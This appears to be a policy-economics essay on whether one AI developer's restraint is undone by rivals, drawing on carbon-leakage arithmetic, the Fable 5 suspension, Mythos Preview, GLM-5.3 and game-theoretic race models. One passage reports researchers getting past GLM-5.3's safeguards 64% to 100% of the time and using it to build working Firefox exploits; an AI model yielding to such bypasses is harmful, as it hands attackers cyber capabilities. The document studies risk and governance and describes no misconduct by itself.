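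Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 one day after the suspension began. In *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, Lambert (2026) notes that this was a Saturday, an unusual day to launch a model, and thinks Z.ai wanted to take advantage of ill feeling towards Anthropic. But *Fable 5突遭下架，GLM-5.2全量开放* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that some of Z.ai's subscribers had started testing the model a couple of days earlier. The suspension may have affected when Z.ai launched the model, but it can't be why Z.ai built it.

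Shen reports that businesses and developers around the world began to reconsider their dependence on American AI. Any who switched to GLM-5.2 got a weaker model than Fable 5. CAISI, a US government testing centre, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, and about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. Z.ai could therefore take some of Anthropic's customers without matching Fable 5's capabilities.

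OpenAI was a closer substitute. By 23 June it had made its security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive and more capable, and Axios reports that the model outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. The change looks like a response to the suspension, though OpenAI may have planned it earlier. OpenAI also couldn't compete freely with its newest model, GPT-5.6. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had asked OpenAI to limit that model to vetted partners.

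The episode is a poor test of voluntary restraint. It lasted 19 days, and Anthropic said from the start that it was trying to restore access, so customers had little reason to sign long contracts elsewhere and researchers little reason to change jobs. A permanent halt would give both groups much more reason to move.

Anthropic's tests also suggest that a withdrawn model can be replaced without any reaction from rivals. The government's concern arose from a report in which Fable 5 had identified several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same ones. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is correct, attackers lost little of this ability when Fable 5 went offline. Economists wouldn't call this leakage, because the other models could already find the vulnerabilities.

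### Mythos Preview

Anthropic had withheld an earlier model by choice. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) describes how the company announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. The model could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without human help. Anthropic gave access only to trusted organisations, which used it to find and fix weaknesses in important software under Project Glasswing.

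Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, a little over four months later. In late September, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete attacks on its own. Four months is at the short end of the usual gap in hacking. But if Lee and Barry's 6–7 months are counted back from GLM-5.3's launch, GLM-5.3 had only caught up with the best closed models of early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Both could be right, because Fasano and colleagues describe a particular ability and Lee and Barry an overall score. Either way, there is no clear sign that withholding Mythos Preview made rivals much faster or slower than usual.

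Restricting Mythos did gain time for defenders. Participants in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had a comparable model. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that there was no longer much point in debating the restriction. On CAISI's evidence, this was premature, because the best open-weight model at the time was about as good at hacking as a closed model from February. A restriction can be worthwhile even if rivals will undo it within months, as long as defenders use that time.

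Z.ai's conduct is the nearest thing to capability leakage in these cases. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that it presented the model as a challenge to restricted access like Anthropic's for Mythos, arguing that smaller security teams and developers of open-source software should have such tools too. Z.ai therefore offered what a more careful developer had held back, and used that developer's restrictions to promote its own model. But it might have trained the same model even if Anthropic had not restricted Mythos, especially once Anthropic had announced that such a model was possible.

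Some of Anthropic's caution may also have spread. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access during the delay. The practical effect seems to have been small. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Researchers at Epoch AI used the model to produce working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each. The model built these attacks from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

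Anthropic still built Mythos Preview and announced it publicly. If it had never developed the model, rivals would have had less to imitate, but defenders would not have had a head start.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried a narrower kind of restraint. According to The Next Web, it removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which still became the best open-weight model overall. This suggests that a developer can sometimes leave out a dangerous ability without falling behind on what most customers want. If so, such restraint should send few customers to rivals.

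The removal may not have made attackers much worse off either. Attackers could already download GLM-5.3 when Moonshot published the weights in November, so the removal reduced the best hacking ability available to them only if K3.1 Pro would otherwise have been better at hacking than GLM-5.3. People who download a model can also train it further, perhaps on the material that Moonshot removed. The weights came out only a month ago, so it is too early to judge how rivals will respond.

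### Does regulation drive AI development abroad?

Companies can also relocate. Heim and colleagues proposed that governments have cloud companies help enforce AI rules by recording large computing jobs and checking their purpose. They warned that the scheme would need support from many countries, because AI work might otherwise move to places with less oversight. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. The Act became law the following year, and OpenAI continued to operate in Europe.

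*Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that governments would gain little by dropping safety rules to stay ahead. The performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a lead gained through deregulation would soon disappear. The article also claims that clear rules help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that regulated markets attract investment. It cites the car industry, crediting environmental standards with creating Tesla and BYD.

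Rich countries tend to have both more rules and more investors, so the claim about investment needs care. The car example also depends on the type of rule. Emissions standards apply to every car sold in a country, so a manufacturer can't escape them by moving its factory. The EU's AI Act similarly covers foreign companies that sell their models in Europe. A ban on training dangerous models would be easier to avoid, since a company could train them in another country. Faivre and Cen draw a similar distinction between taxes on consumption and taxes on data centres.

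*Mutually Assured Deregulation* acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation is about environmental rules, and cites a review that found generally small effects on competitiveness. The European studies of carbon leakage also suggest small effects, but they mostly concern heavy industry. Computers are easier to move, as China's ban on Bitcoin mining showed. But a frontier developer would also have to find another country with enough advanced chips and electricity and persuade its researchers to move there, so it is probably more mobile than a steelmaker but less mobile than a Bitcoin miner.

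The argument that leads vanish quickly also weakens the case for restraint. If rivals can match a new model within months, a country gains little by racing ahead, and a developer that withholds the model gains only a few months of safety. Restraint would work better if rivals catch up mainly by copying the leader, because they would then slow down when the leader stopped.

The suspension of Fable 5 suggests that regulation can help foreign developers even if no company relocates. Anthropic stayed in the United States, but its customers abroad learned that the American government could cut them off overnight. That gave them a reason to consider a Chinese open-weight model, which they could keep running on their own computers whatever the American or Chinese government decided.

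## What do models of AI races say one developer's restraint achieves?

We can learn little from the few real cases about how rivals would respond if a frontier developer stopped for good. Economists have tried to work this out with game theory, by specifying what each developer wants and calculating what it would do. They have to assume how dangerous AI is and how quickly rivals catch up, so their models can't be used to estimate either. But the models do show that the effect of restraint depends above all on whether a disaster would hurt every developer and whether followers copy the leader.

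### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) started this literature. It models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, which is partly luck, and chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus caution wins. If its caution is 0.5, there is a 50% chance that its AI causes a disaster. The losers' caution doesn't affect this risk, because they never finish.

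Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. There are n teams, skill ranges from 0 to μ, and e measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). Each team chooses a caution level equal to the lower of μ/(e·n) and 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. If the two teams know each other's skill, their chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a team with a close rival takes more risks.

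We can work out what one team could achieve alone from Armstrong and colleagues' assumptions, although they don't address the question themselves. Suppose one of the two teams publicly commits to complete safety. If the other team kept its caution at 0.5, the chance of disaster would fall only to 44%, because the careful team would usually lose. But the other team can now win while taking less risk, and a disaster would ruin it too, so its best choice is to raise its caution to about 0.82. The chance of disaster then falls to about 12%. Leakage is negative here, since one team's restraint makes the other more careful. The commitment would achieve less with five teams, because the other four would still be racing each other.

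### A private prize and a shared disaster

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race over time in which several labs start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and try to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its AI more capable and serving customers.

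A slower lab knows more about safety by the time it reaches each level of capability, but it also has dangerous AI for longer. In Gan's main example, the extra knowledge matters more, so going slower is safer.

In one model, a disaster at any lab ruins all of them. If there is no disaster, every lab keeps its stake, a business of equal value, and one lab also wins a prize. With three labs, finishing a year before two rivals that finish together raises a lab's chance of the prize from 33% to 55%. A lab that speeds up therefore gets the whole benefit of its better odds, while two thirds of the expected damage falls on the other labs.

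In the main example, three labs each spend 50% of their computing on capability research. They finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of disaster along the way. If one rule held all three to the same pace, chosen to maximise their joint profits, they would spend 0.06% on capability research and take 69 months, with a 6% chance of disaster.

The 18 months and the 75% are judgments that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also chose how much a head start matters so that the labs would spend exactly 50%. Gan is therefore assuming that labs race this fast, not predicting it, and uses the model to examine what would change if one of them slowed down.

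### When do rivals slow down too?

When one lab slows a little, its rivals become more likely to win the prize. This gives them a reason to slow down, because they now expect to gain more if everyone survives, and a further head start would add proportionally less to that gain. But it can also give them a reason to speed up. A head start is worth most to a lab whose chance of winning is near 50%, and in a crowded race, one lab's slowdown moves its rivals closer to 50%.

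Let V be the prize, B the stake and p a lab's chance of winning. The lab expects B + V·p if there is no disaster. A small head start raises this by a fraction proportional to

V·p(1 − p) / (B + V·p)

As p rises, the fraction falls if V·p² is greater than B(1 − 2p). In a level race between N labs, p is 1/N, so rivals slow down if

V/B > N(N − 2)

| Number of labs (N) | Rivals slow down if the prize is more than | Prize as a share of the labs' total value at that point |
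|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 3 times the stake | 50% |
| 4 | 8 times the stake | 67% |

If the prize is worth five times the stake, one lab's restraint makes its rivals slow down in a race between two or three labs but speed up in a race between four. With only two labs, the other always slows down, because it already had a 50% chance of winning and any improvement in its odds makes the contest less close.

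A bigger prize makes every lab race harder to begin with, but it also makes rivals more likely to slow down when one lab restrains itself. In Hoel's climate model, by contrast, other countries always respond to one country's extra emissions cut by cutting less themselves.

The condition also applies only to small amounts of restraint. Gan's main example has three labs and a prize of three times the stake, which is exactly on the boundary. Rivals in that example don't react if one lab slows slightly, but they slow down too if it slows a lot.

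### One restrained lab out of three

Gan calculates what happens if one of the three labs restrains itself and the other two respond in their own interest. The leakage rates in the last column are approximate because they are calculated from the published risks, which are rounded.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab holds back | Risk if all three do | Share of the rule's benefit | Leakage rate |
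|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% | −23% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% | −15% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% | −14% |

A lab that almost stops its capability research thus achieves 27% of what a rule for everyone would achieve. Not all of the other 73% is leakage, because one lab is only a third of this industry and couldn't achieve the whole reduction even if its rivals didn't react.

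The leakage rate depends on how the rivals' contribution to the danger changes. This can be measured with cumulative hazards, which add up across labs, unlike chances of disaster. If P is the chance of disaster, the cumulative hazard is −ln(1 − P). In the full race it is 1.39, or 0.46 for each lab. The restrained lab cuts its own hazard by 0.44, to 0.02. The industry's total falls by 0.54, to 0.84, so the rivals' combined hazard must have fallen by the other 0.10. Leakage is −0.10/0.44, or about −23%.

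So one lab's restraint achieves little here because the other two are still racing, not because they undo its effect. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, they finish after about 20 months instead of 18.

Two assumptions may make this result look better than it would be in practice. One is that each lab is a separate source of danger. If only the most advanced AI were dangerous, removing one of three evenly matched competitors would hardly help. The chance of disaster would fall only from 75% to about 71% if the rivals still slowed to 35%.

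The other is that a restrained lab loses nothing to its rivals except its place in the race. The labs' payoffs don't include revenue from customers, and every lab's computing power grows at the same rate whatever the lab does. The model therefore leaves out the most obvious causes of positive leakage, which are customers, researchers and chips moving to a rival.

A voluntary pledge also wouldn't last in the model, because a lab at the slow pace can always gain by speeding up again. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083, while under a rule that served all three labs, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough. Most of the difference comes from the prize, since a lab that delays alone loses some of its chance of winning to the others.

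### Followers who copy the leader

The three labs in that example learn nothing from each other. Gan also considers the opposite extreme, in which every lab publishes its findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and each faces the full danger its own research creates, so the labs slow to the same pace as under the common rule. This result shows how much secrecy contributes to the race, but it is of limited use as a plan for stopping it, because labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals read what they publish.

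*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower does its own research and copies the leader, and copying closes about a tenth of the gap each month. As the gap narrows, there is less left to copy. If the leader halts, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, with copying accounting for 81% of its speed at the start.

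However, the 12 months is an input that Gan also took from the AI Futures Project and used to work out the 81%. The model therefore shows how much copying someone has to believe in to expect a halted leader to stay ahead for a year. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in only 4.4 months. Kimi's progress while American companies were defending against distillation suggests that 81% is too high for the best Chinese developers, though nobody has measured the actual figure.

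In the same model, a monthly ceiling on risk backfires. It lowers the leader's own chance of causing a disaster but raises the worldwide chance of one, which amounts to a leakage rate above 100%. The ceiling slows the leader mainly near the end, when the follower can catch up at a very high level of capability. Gan also assumes that the follower's safety research is half as productive, so the follower's progress carries more risk, just as steel from a dirtier factory carries more emissions.

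### When can two labs slow down together?

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two labs that each choose a speed between 0 and 1. They can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a constant speed g, whatever the labs do. While the more advanced lab is ahead of that knowledge, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both labs' profits. The less advanced lab does not add to this risk.

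A lab's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. The labs can race at full speed, or they can pace, which means advancing only as fast as safety does and running no risk. What they do depends on the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as bad as it is:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), they can't sustain pacing. Racing is worth the risk even if both do it.
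- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, either can last. Each lab will pace if it expects the other to, and race if it expects the other to race.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing can last but constant racing can't, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never did.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9. Two level labs are each worth 0.40 if both pace and 0.345 if both race, so both would rather pace. But a lab with a small lead is worth only 0.340 if it slows down, lets a racing rival catch up and then resumes racing. The leader has a reason to slow down only if it expects the rival to stop racing once they are level.

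In this middle range, the same two labs could either pace or race at the same levels of danger and profit, depending on what each believes about the other. If the follower catches up and then paces, it undoes none of the leader's restraint. If it keeps racing, the leader has gained only the time the follower took to catch up.

These results depend on a disaster hurting every lab, whichever one causes it. A lab that expected to survive its rival's mistakes would have no self-interested reason to respond to the rival's restraint by holding back too. But the model also assumes that labs care only about their profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if labs also cared about the harm to everyone else.

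### Why hidden progress matters

Each lab may see its rival's progress only after a delay, because companies keep new AI internal before releasing it. A lab that has promised restraint could then race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. The rival's threat to race in response deters cheating only if the cheating lab can't gain too much before the rival finds out.

The greater the hazard, the longer the delay in noticing cheating that pacing can survive. With the same parameters, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing survives delays of up to about 0.61, where 1 is the time a racing lab takes to gain one unit of capability. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit is only about 0.09. At hazards above 1, pacing survives any delay, because cheating is too dangerous to be worthwhile even if nobody notices. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that labs could shorten the delay by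 letting outside evaluators track their internal progress.

An agreement to pause can become less worthwhile the longer it lasts. In Gan's model of two countries, computing keeps growing while both hold back, so a country that cheats can advance faster. After two years, the time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months to less than six. The agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months.

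*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), assumes that a lab that stops can never restart, and that developing AI is dangerous but having it is not. If each lab sees immediately when the other stops, the race can only go so far. At some point the danger is so great that each lab knows the other would stop if it did. If a lab stops before that point, its rival may continue.

If each lab is slow enough to notice that its rival has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. In the main example, where disaster arrives at a rate of 1, this can happen when the detection rate is below 1/15. At that boundary, the rival has only about a 6% chance of noticing a stop before disaster strikes. So even a small chance that the rival will respond can make it worthwhile to stop first, because survival is worth so much more than a few more months of racing.

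That conclusion relies on the rival stopping once it knows. If each lab suspects that the other might never stop, the outcome depends on trust as well as transparency. Both labs race to disaster when trust is low enough, but when it is moderate, they can either stop together at once or race.

Better detection can backfire, because it tempts each lab to wait for proof that the other has stopped. In one example, each lab thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is the kind that would ever stop. As detection gets faster, it becomes impossible for the labs to stop together, but a lab doesn't benefit from stopping first until detection is about four times faster than that.

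### People in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a game like this. They analysed the choices of 338 people, paired online as competing technology companies. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

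Unsafe choices created a risk of losing everything, but only for a player who won or tied. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that their attitudes to risk would help explain their choices. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people responded to their rival's choices. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen safe development, the odds of choosing unsafe development were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen it.

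The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The pattern also depended on what the player had just done. The researchers hadn't planned these tests in advance, so the results should be checked in another experiment.

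If the patterns are real, rivals respond to restraint in a mildly encouraging way. A player who chooses safe development sets an example and lets the rival get ahead, and both seem to make the rival more careful. The restrained player is then behind, under pressure and tempted to give up.

We can't tell from the experiment whether people would behave the same way if the danger were shared. A player's unsafe choices never put the rival's money at risk, and a player who lost the race faced no risk at all, however recklessly they had played. In a real race, a careful developer could lose and still suffer a disaster.

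## Does the arithmetic of carbon leakage carry over to AI risk?

The arithmetic of carbon leakage carries over to AI risk in part. When a developer holds back, its rivals respond, much as foreign oil producers do when a country closes its wells, and their response may undo some, all or none of the benefit. But the danger from an AI system depends on who builds it and how, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it. A leakage rate that counts only capability can therefore be a poor guide to how restraint affects risk.

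### What carries over

A developer that holds back withdraws supply, so the closest match is the leakage formula for leaving oil in the ground. In that formula, leakage is high if other producers can expand easily and customers don't want to go without. In AI, it would be high if rivals have spare chips and customers would rather switch models than stop using them.

Rivals can expand much faster if they already have what the developer withdraws. If one of several companies with equally good models withdraws its own, the others need only more chips to serve its customers, so leakage should be close to 100%, as with Shell's resale of fuel. If the developer withholds something that nobody else can build yet, customers can't buy a substitute at any price until rivals have done the research, just as oil producers have to find new fields before they can replace much withdrawn oil.

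Wider coalitions should also leak less, because fewer rivals remain outside them. In the oil example, where leakage was 62%, cutting the other producers' share of supply from 80% to 40% reduces leakage to 44%. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly concludes that coalitions are usually better placed to address AI risks than single companies or countries. But nobody has estimated the elasticities for AI, so the formula can only be used to predict whether leakage will rise or fall, not by how much.

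The formula also describes how much of something people use, so it suits harms that grow with use, such as job losses. It is a poor fit for the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, because one user may be enough to cause the harm.

### Weighting leakage by risk

The main reason to doubt the comparison is that some developers are more careful than others. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, bases the company's strategy on this difference. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the chance of misuse depends on a developer's safeguards, and that the chance of losing control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains and inspects it.

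Suppose a developer withholds a capability that would have carried 100 units of risk, and rivals replace 60% of it. The effect on total risk depends on how risky each unit of capability is in their hands:

| Rivals' risk per unit, compared with the developer's | Risk that rivals add | Change in total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 30 | −70 |
| The same | 60 | −40 |
| 1.5 times | 90 | −10 |
| 1.67 times | 100 | 0 |
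| Twice | 120 | +20 |

If rivals replace 60% of the AI development that a company gives up, the company's restraint increases total risk when the rivals' development is more than 1.67 times as risky per unit (1 divided by 0.6). The threshold is about 3.3 times if they replace 30%, and about 1.1 times if they replace 90%.

Oil from different producers is too similar for this to happen often, but AI developers can differ much more. One may test a model for months and keep its weights secure, while another publishes its model's weights with safeguards that users can easily remove.

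The ratio also depends on the kind of harm. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) lists lost jobs and financial inequality among people's reasons for wanting slower progress. A worker who loses her job to a careful company's model is no better off than one who loses it to a careless company's, so the ratio for job losses is close to 1 and capability behaves much like carbon. For cyberattacks, the ratio could be far higher. A developer that holds back could therefore protect some jobs and still make cyberattacks more likely.

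Developers have an interest in believing that their rivals are dangerous. If two companies each think the other is twice as risky, both will conclude that holding back would backfire, but at most one of them can be right. An outside assessment of both would be more useful than either company's opinion.

Restraint may also change how careful rivals are with everything else they build. Amodei says that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Suppose rivals already account for 300 units of risk, and a developer that holds back loses this influence, making them 10% riskier. That adds 30 units, so in the example with equally careful rivals, the benefit of restraint falls from 40 units to 10.

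This is the view of a chief executive defending his company's strategy, and his evidence is his own experience of recruiting. He also concedes that staying ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company can have some of this influence without leading.

### The first builder and the least careful one

Emissions add up, so a cut by any country helps. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that other shared benefits don't work this way. In weakest-link cases, the smallest contribution sets the benefit for everyone, so a larger contribution from anyone else adds nothing. In best-shot cases, only the largest contribution counts.

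In *Why cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett classifies global problems in a similar way. According to a review by Anomaly (2009), slowing climate change takes the combined effort of many countries, eradicating polio takes every country, and a single country could deflect an asteroid. The book also has a separate chapter on mutual restraint, in which states agree on what not to do. A joint halt to AI development would fit that category, but what one developer can achieve alone still depends on how the risks combine. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville and Baum, 2021) likewise distinguishes AI problems that depend on a single actor from those that depend on several.

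Consider three developers, A, B and C, whose AI would cause a disaster with a probability of 5%, 10% and 20% respectively. Suppose that nobody reacts when one of them stops, so there is no leakage at all. The chance of disaster is then:

| What determines the danger | All three build | A stops | C stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every developer adds its own risk | 31.6% | 28.0% | 14.5% |
| Only the first to finish matters, and each is equally likely to be first | 11.7% | 15.0% | 7.5% |
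| Only the least careful matters | 20.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

If A, the most careful developer, stops, the danger falls slightly under the first rule, rises under the second and doesn't change under the third. So restraint can fail or backfire even when the leakage rate is zero, which can't happen with carbon.

How the risks from different companies combine probably depends on the type of danger. If several companies could each lose control of a powerful system, their risks add up. The risk of misuse depends mostly on the model with the weakest safeguards, because attackers will choose that one. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) notes that even if OpenAI made all its own systems safe, others might still deploy dangerous ones.

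The second rule, under which the winner's caution alone sets the risk, is the usual one in race models, including *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021). It makes sense only if the first powerful AI determines what happens afterwards. The table also assumes A is as likely to win as C. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that unsafe AI is faster and easier to build, so the winner could be whoever cares least about safety. In that case A would probably have lost anyway, so its withdrawal makes less difference.

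Hirshleifer's theory predicts that people contribute more reliably when the smallest contribution sets the result, since anyone who shirks lowers the result for everyone, including herself. Harrison and Hirshleifer found this in their experiments, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*. The finding is only mildly encouraging for AI, because someone who shirks in such an experiment saves a little effort, whereas a developer that neglects safety might win the market.

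Weakest-link problems give careful developers a reason to help careless ones, as rich countries help poor ones vaccinate against polio. If A shared safety methods that halved C's risk, the chance of disaster would fall under all three rules, to 23.1%, 8.3% and 10% respectively, whereas it would fall under only one if A stopped.

### Copying

Only one country can burn a given barrel of oil, but any number of companies can use the same idea for training a model. A developer that stops producing ideas therefore leaves its rivals with less competition but also with fewer ideas to use.

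Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, expect an American slowdown to slow Chinese companies too, because those companies would have weaker models to imitate and worse algorithms to steal. josefely argues that a unilateral slowdown doesn't work. The two views are partly compatible, because a follower can advance more slowly than before and still overtake a leader that has stopped.

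In climate policy, the spread of knowledge is a reason to cut emissions unilaterally, because foreign firms copy clean technology. An AI developer's research can help its rivals with both capabilities and safety, so a developer that closes its laboratory gives them less help with both. Ideally it would keep publishing its safety research and withhold its capabilities research, but the same research often serves both purposes.

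AI also increasingly helps to build better AI, whereas burning oil does little to help anyone extract more. A follower that reaches the leader's level gains a better research tool as well as a better product. Its past speed may therefore be a poor guide to how fast it would progress if the leader stopped.

### A handful of developers

Elasticities describe the average response of many buyers and sellers, but there are only a few frontier developers, so much depends on what one or two boards decide. A rival might ignore a competitor's pause, exploit it or join it, and an average of these responses would not describe any of them.

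Agreement is also easier when few parties are involved. The heads of the leading AI companies know each other, while herders on a crowded pasture may not, and they can watch how their rivals respond to a first step. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* that Anthropic took such a step at the end of November 2026. It delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model this way.

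Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. This is some evidence that investors will not punish restraint, though the delay was short, and investors may have liked the prospect of a law that would also bind Anthropic's competitors. A week later, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on measuring but not on the limit, according to Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026).

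### Spending a lead on safety

Suppose a leading developer pauses for a year and its only rival is three months behind. After three months the rival reaches the leader's level and continues at its usual pace. The twelve-month pause therefore delays the most advanced AI in the world by three months. The nine-month difference is not leakage, because the rival would have made the same progress without the pause.

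If the rival relied on the leader for a third of its speed, it would advance at two thirds of its former pace and need 4.5 months to reach the same level. Leakage would then be negative, because the rival's slowdown would add six weeks to the delay. The delay would stay at 4.5 months if the rival returned to its old pace once it had caught up. If it stayed slow, it would make only eight months' progress during the year, and the frontier would be seven months late.

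By this reasoning, Anthropic's six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. But in October, OpenAI and Google had models about as good as Anthropic's, so the delay may not slow progress at the frontier unless those two companies slow down too.

Postponing a tonne of emissions by three months makes almost no difference to long-term warming, but postponing a dangerous AI by three months could make a large difference if researchers use the time to learn how to control it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk, but would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to show the problems that researchers need to study.

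*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives another reason to value time. Researchers can use each generation of AI to work on safety, but if development goes twice as fast, they have half as long to do so before the next generation arrives.

A developer can therefore use its lead to pause, while a country that cuts its emissions has nothing comparable to use. The developer has to time the pause well, though, because if it stops too early, there may be little to study. If it stops after building something dangerous, the danger may continue during the pause, as Fudenberg and Koh assume in their model.

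### Chip export controls

Export controls have no close counterpart in climate policy. The equivalent would be a country that closed its oil wells and also refused to sell drilling rigs to other producers. In the supply-side formula, export controls lower rivals' elasticity of supply. In the oil example, reducing that elasticity from 1 to 0.25 cut leakage from 62% to 29%.

But American export controls restrict foreign developers, while an American developer's closest rivals are other American companies. The controls also don't make a foreign developer more careful with the chips it has, and they could make its government less willing to negotiate. Amodei wants the United States to keep the controls while seeking a safety agreement with China.

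Governments could regulate domestic rivals through cloud companies. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could refuse to supply large amounts of computing to developers without a licence. A licence could also require safety measures, which an export ban does not do.

### Conditions on market access

The nearest equivalent of a border charge is a rule that companies may sell an AI system in a country only if they meet certain safety conditions, wherever they trained it. Like the EU's AI Act, such a rule would still apply if a company moved its data centres abroad.

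A safety requirement for AI models sold in Europe would share a weakness with the carbon border charge. Just as a steelmaker can send only its clean steel to Europe, an AI company could sell a safe model there while using a dangerous one in its own laboratory. People can also download open-weight models from abroad without going through customs.

A border charge also rises with every tonne of emissions, whereas a company either meets a safety condition or doesn't. Some rules would apply only to models above a certain size. In discussing taxes and liability, Faivre and Cen warn that companies tend to restructure around such cut-offs.

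Trade restrictions can nevertheless help a coalition grow. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, imposed trade sanctions on countries that refused to comply once enough others had signed. The Kyoto Protocol set targets for 38 rich countries and gave the rest a reason to stay out. Anomaly adds that good substitutes for ozone-damaging chemicals were fairly cheap, while clean energy was not. A developer that gives up its best model sacrifices a great deal, so AI looks more like the climate case.

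Free permits are a less promising model. *AI Cap-and-Trade* would base each company's free allowance on the energy its computing uses. A company that halved the energy needed for each operation could do twice as much computing with the same allowance, so the scheme rewards efficiency without limiting what the AI can do.

### Joint pacing

Joint pacing, in which developers slow down together, is the counterpart of a climate coalition. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed in July by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to make joint pacing possible. It says that competition puts each company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

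The coalition so far doesn't limit the speed of AI development. In late September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

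Safety requirements without a speed limit can cause a different kind of leakage, in which labs respond by racing faster. If every lab in Gan's race model has to spend 25% of its computing on safety instead of 5%, they all put the remaining 75% into capabilities, up from 50%. The chance of disaster still falls, from 75% to about 54%, but the faster race cancels part of the gain.
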